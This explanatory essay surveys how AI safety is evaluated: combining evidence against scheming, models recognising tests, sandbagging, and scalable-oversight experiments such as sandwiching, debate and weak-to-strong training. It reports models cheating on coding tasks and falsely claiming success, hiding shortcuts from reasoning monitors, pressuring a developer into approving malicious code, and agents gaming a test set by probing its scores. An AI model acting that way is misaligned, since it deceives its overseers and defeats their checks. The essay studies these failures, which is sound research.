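Even if every paper is sound given its stated uncertainty, people can go wrong when they add the papers up. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose people start by thinking scheming as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their behaviour, and there is a 10% chance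 that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

or some 50 times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Anthropic has to combine evidence in this way to conclude that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that pervades their behaviour. Its four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training its current models received, and tests of those models. Each claim on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if models can hide their misalignment from every test Anthropic has used, neither the earlier models' good record nor the current models'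 results would be much evidence against it.

#### Training agents for tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main remedies. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then be better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the results of bad tests. People could not check whether the skill carried over, because they have no way to judge the harder task.

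The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which people break a hard task into parts that they can judge. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, a person might need to settle only one decisive point. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some parts will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated.

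They also suggest reducing the number of results that people have to combine. An agent would periodically distil a large body of research into a few new studies, and developers would score these by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have few enough studies to examine properly. However, a high score would show only that the new studies captured the original conclusions, not that those conclusions were correct.

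The argument shows how automated research could fail, but not how likely it is to do so. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures that one model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and another falsely reported success on 29%. But they accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. They also somewhat overstate the lack of safe feedback. The unauthorised access in Anthropic's tests was a real failure that developers could learn from without a catastrophe. Such incidents are more helpful if more capable models fail in similar ways, which nobody can observe until those models exist.

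### Good results under test

Unlike an ECG network, some more general AI systems can detect that they are being tested. Even a system that cannot may do well on a test for reasons that no longer apply outside it.

Training is the simplest reason a score can be gamed. Developers adjust a model to raise the score, and this process favors any change that does so, whether or not it serves the score's purpose. This works well as long as the score and the purpose agree, but where they differ, further training can raise the score at the expense of the purpose.

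Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

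A measure stays more informative if nobody trains against it. Developers can keep some tests out of training, but as with Obermeyer's locked data, this works only until someone uses the results to choose between versions. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

#### Models that recognise tests

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested (*evaluation awareness*). Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal workings during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36% (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Another model assigned the scores, so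 these percentages may be wrong too.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the tests that it does not recognise then provide evidence of how it behaves otherwise. If it recognises a share a of n clean tests, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n).

If a model recognised 43% of 15,965 tests, the highest failure rate compatible with the results would rise only from 1.9 to 3.3 in 10,000. At 99.9%, only about 16 tests would count, and the failure rate could be as high as 17%. The effect may be worse than the formula suggests, because tests of extreme situations, where good behaviour matters most, may also be the easiest to recognise.

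A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it may also do things it would otherwise avoid, because it treats the consequences as unreal. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are compatible with the second possibility, since Claude's instructions described a simulation but the computers it entered were real. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gives almost no estimate of how recognising them changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is reasonable, because without such an estimate nobody knows how to correct the test results.

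Experts can disagree about why a model behaved well even when they have the same test results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. Better scores on the same kind of test could not settle this, because both explanations predict them.

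Testers could give a model the same tasks in more and less realistic forms and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does not, that is evidence of *evaluation invariance*, meaning that the model behaves consistently whether or not it classifies a task as a test. This evidence would cover only the differences that the testers thought to vary. Developers can also examine what models do in real use, where there is no test to recognise, but then they have to wait for rare failures to occur.

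#### Arguing from what a model cannot do

These problems matter little if a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

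The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions while the company was reviewing it.

Limits on a model's capabilities are a better basis for confidence than a record of good behaviour, because capabilities are easier to test than how the model would behave unobserved. But a model could perform badly on these tests on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers this possibility alongside evaluation awareness when it assesses chemical and biological risks. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Even if neither has happened, limited capability becomes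 a weaker basis for confidence as models improve.

### A fixed network and a changing model

EAGLE tested one fixed network for one purpose. The trial took most of a year, but its results remained relevant to anyone who used the same version on similar patients.

Evaluators of general models have far less time. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and published a summary on 1 September. It could run the model for ten working days, and relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR calls the assessment preliminary, although it covered only the model's ability to do AI research. By mid-November, before a trial as long as EAGLE would have ended, Anthropic had published a report on the model's successor, Mythos 5.2.

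The number of uses is as much of a problem as the pace. Showing that a model fails at most once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 test cases without a failure. A model with 500 different uses would need 1.5 million cases for each version, and somebody would have to know the right answer to every one. The figure of 500 is arbitrary, since nobody has a complete list of what people do with these models. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing agents over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, so most organisations that use agents cannot afford to test them thoroughly.

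Evidence about an older version is still partly relevant to a newer one. Mayo's rebuilt ECG network performed about as well as the original in similar patients, and successive general models may also share much of their training. Developers can rerun many tests automatically whenever they change a model, while cardiologists cannot repeat a trial so quickly. But the old tests provide the least evidence about what is new, such as an ability the previous version lacked.

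A hospital can make a general model more like an ECG network by keeping one version, restricting it to one task and testing it on that task in a trial. If the task is choosing which patients to scan, failures are frequent, visible within days and mostly harmless, so the hospital can count them. The trial would not show whether the same model gives good advice about drug doses. Each time the developer released a better version, the hospital would also have to decide whether the improvement justified another trial.

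## Oversight methods tested on questions with known answers

People may have to decide whether to act on an AI system's answer even when nobody can find out whether it is right. Researchers have proposed methods to help them decide, such as questioning the system at length or having two systems argue before a judge. Researchers can test a method on questions whose answers they already know. An overseer who doesn't know the answers uses the method to judge the AI's output, and the researchers count how many judgments were right.

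A test of oversight compares the overseer's judgments with known answers, much as cardiologists validated ECG networks by comparing the networks' estimates with echocardiograms. If a method does well, people have some reason to use it on questions without known answers, just as doctors rely on a network's track record when a patient gets no scan.

### Questioning a model that knows more

In 2021 Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a test in which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it without help from experts. The experts, who know more than the model, score the result at the end.

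In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with a language model while answering four-option questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Long stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
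| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, participants beat the model's best score by about 10 percentage points on both sets. But they were overconfident. When their combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't be told and which could show participants what tactics worked.

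Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for much of the gain on exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In line with this, they were right most often when they had not talked to the model, and they sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on ones they got right (4.5).

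As a rough estimate, suppose participants knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed the rest. Alone, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57%, which matches their actual score. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57% of the time, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%, which also matches the actual result. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. Still, participants could have scored this well without catching a single mistake on questions they could not have answered themselves.

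This strategy provides less oversight as models improve. If a model knows everything its overseer knows and is right 95% of the time, an overseer who defers to it will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch none of its mistakes.

On the stories, the same calculation predicts a score of about 72%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Here they could check the model by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the text.

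#### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia's team then ran an experiment in which people had time to check. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

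The participants with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and those without got 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 was right on 75%. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than someone who had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but usually not much. Suppose research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure of an answer and finds nothing against it should end up

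0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79% sure.

Her confidence should also drop to zero on the wrong answers she exposes, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they were giving too much weight to whatever seemed to support the model. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

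The suggestions may have failed because they were not very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Experts might also have used the research time better than freelancers did. Recchia and colleagues therefore caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods.

Recchia and colleagues conclude that, in other tests too, an oversight method should beat simply accepting the model's answers. In earlier experiments that favoured debate, researchers compared it with advice from an AI assigned to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Anyone who always trusted that adviser would have scored 50%, which is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten ordinary consultation with a leading model.

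*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before following a debate between AI systems to 57.6% after. Comparing judges with their own earlier beliefs rules out the possibility that they already knew the answers, but it is an easier test than whether they can beat the model. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this increase is not evidence of a benefit.

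### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions draw on several fields, so no single expert can tell whether an AI has answered them correctly. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking experts only which answers are wrong. A cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's disease may still be certain it is not a heart disease.

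Suppose an AI has to decide which of four specialties each patient's disease belongs to. For each patient, researchers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask whether the disease is in that specialist's field. In 300 cases the specialist says no, and in 30 of these the AI had chosen the specialty that was ruled out, so those 30 answers are wrong. Each "no" rules out one of the three wrong specialties at random, so this check catches only about a third of the AI's mistakes. The AI therefore made about 90 mistakes in the 300 cases, and its accuracy was about 70%.

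In general, if there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases,

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

Here q is 270 / 300 = 0.9, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The researchers can calculate this without knowing the right answer in any of the 300 cases.

The estimate is less precise than one based on known answers. In this example, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 60% to 80%. To match that precision, researchers need 1 + (K − 2) / accuracy times as many cases, which is about four times as many here. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, they would need 71 times as many. When Yin and colleagues tested the method on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it estimated a model's accuracy at 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. It worked much better on medical abstracts, where it gave 69%, against 70% from known answers.

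The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If 5% of their rejections in the example were wrong, the AI would appear to be about 61% accurate instead of 70%. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgments from the known answers, so their experiments tested the arithmetic but not how reliably real specialists can rule out their own field.

If specialists can do that, the researchers could also find the right answer by asking all four, since one would say yes. The method therefore reduces the work of checking answers to questions that no single expert can answer, but it does not extend to questions that the experts could not answer even together.

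### Overseeing a much more capable system

A method that works when the AI is slightly more capable than its overseer may fail when the gap is wide. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games in which one language model oversees another that is trying to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the weaker player is d points behind, its chance of winning is

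1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

Each model had a rating for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

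| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had the highest success rate of the four. However, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so debate achieved almost nothing at this gap. More encouragingly for debate, judges did better when they were more capable, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

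The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest system directly, but all of them have to succeed. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could make the next more likely to fail.

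In most of the games, the estimated success rate fell further as the gap grew, but the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts for real systems. The researchers had instructed the models to deceive. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, so there was no independent right answer. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their planted faults worked, though the ones that worked were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

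### Training a strong model with a weak one

Instead of helping people judge better, developers could hope that a strong model learns the right lesson from imperfect judgments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small AI model in the role of the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is

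performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 70%, and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the fraction of the gap recovered is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. A method that encouraged it to favor its own answer when it disagreed with a label raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 could outperform the weaker model because it had already learned a great deal in earlier training and needed the labels mainly to identify the task. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the strong model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. That task matters most for oversight, since developers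 use such predictions to train chatbots.

If training went on too long, the strong model began to copy its teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment recovered an extra 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks. Identifying that moment required the correct answers, so developers without them could not do the same.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their experiments may be too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may learn people's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 learned a small model's. GPT-4's initial training data also probably included human discussions of similar questions. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge would not have appeared in human writing, and may be harder to draw out.

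AI agents have since obtained far better scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, with a small model as the teacher. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

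The agents exploited being able to submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They sometimes changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They also tried many random starting points for training and kept the one that happened to score highest. This made the test set much less useful, a problem Obermeyer's team had tried to prevent by locking some of its data away. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming questions, the best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics.

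### Contradictions as evidence of error

Overseers can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that forecasts the 2026 football World Cup. If it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

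A contradiction can also show the minimum size of the error. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 50% chance, the two forecasts add up to 120% instead of 100%. Whatever the true chance is, their errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

The researchers tested Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.5 when the position was rotated or mirrored. Its playing record could not have revealed these mistakes, because a program can misjudge some positions badly and still win nearly all its games.

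Language models contradicted themselves much more often. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied a suspect bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. They also checked GPT-4's forecasts for contradictions, then told it to consider each question together with its opposite before answering.

| Check on GPT-4's forecasts | Serious failures before | Serious failures after |
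| --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities agree with each other | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction greatly reduced the contradictions it targeted, but not the others. A developer who saw only the first check might have concluded that GPT-4's forecasts had become more coherent.

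Consistent answers are weak evidence that a model is right. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the first two checks perfectly. An ECG network that only estimated age, without detecting heart disease, would give the same output for two recordings made a minute apart, and its risk estimates would rise as patients grew older, as they should. Consistency is even weaker evidence if a model has been trained to be consistent, as in one of the Claude agents' most successful methods.

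### Questions whose answers nobody knows

Tests with known answers can only include questions that somebody has answered, and those may differ from the questions for which people most need oversight. Doctors have a similar problem with unscanned patients, but researchers can scan some of them. That is how they found that the original Mayo network missed most of the weak hearts in the Russian study. Researchers can't run a similar check on a question that no expert or instrument can answer.

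Researchers can check whether a method still works on different questions with known answers, and the results so far are discouraging. One of the agents' better methods had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original test. When Wen's team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, scores improved by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge properly, which may be true. Without known answers to score against, they might have missed the problem, and Anthropic might have adopted an ineffective method.

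*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that strong models rarely used their abilities as fully when their weaker teacher had to label data unlike its own training data. Human overseers would often be in the teacher's position, because their experience comes from problems they can solve.

Methods that use no human labels can also fail by picking up the distinction most salient to the model when it is not the one people want. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a deliberately impossible task, in which the right answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than guessing because it had no information about this preference. In practice, the failure could be harder to spot. If developers want to know whether a plan is safe, but the most salient distinction is whether people would approve of it,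 the method may give confident and consistent answers about approval instead of safety. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that conspicuous features unrelated to the truth misled every method it tested, and that earlier tests on tidier data had probably been too optimistic. It warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to check against.

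Test questions also tend to be simpler than real ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to compare two designs for the same machine-learning experiment, one with a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choice could depend on which design came first. A real research proposal may have several interacting flaws and comes with no correct version for comparison, so the models would probably do worse on it.

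Sandwiching usually relies on questions that experts can answer, but better tests can use recorded facts that no expert could have worked out, such as an echocardiogram result or the gender of a blog's author. Language models can infer an author's gender from the text much better than people can, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* found that human labels did not bring out the model's full ability on this task. It resembles overseeing a superhuman system more closely than an exam question does, although guessing an author's gender has little in common with judging whether a powerful AI is safe.

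Researchers could also test an oversight method on questions that nobody has answered yet but somebody soon will. For example, overseers could judge an AI's written proofs before anyone translates them into Lean. As with forecasts of future events, the answers could not leak. If the method failed more often on harder proofs, researchers could measure how quickly it got worse. They would still have to guess how it would do on proofs too difficult for anyone to formalise, and they could not run the test on fuzzy tasks, which never get an agreed answer.

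*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using any of these oversight methods in production. Such use would show whether a method was practical and what it cost, but it could not show how often the overseers were right on questions without known answers.
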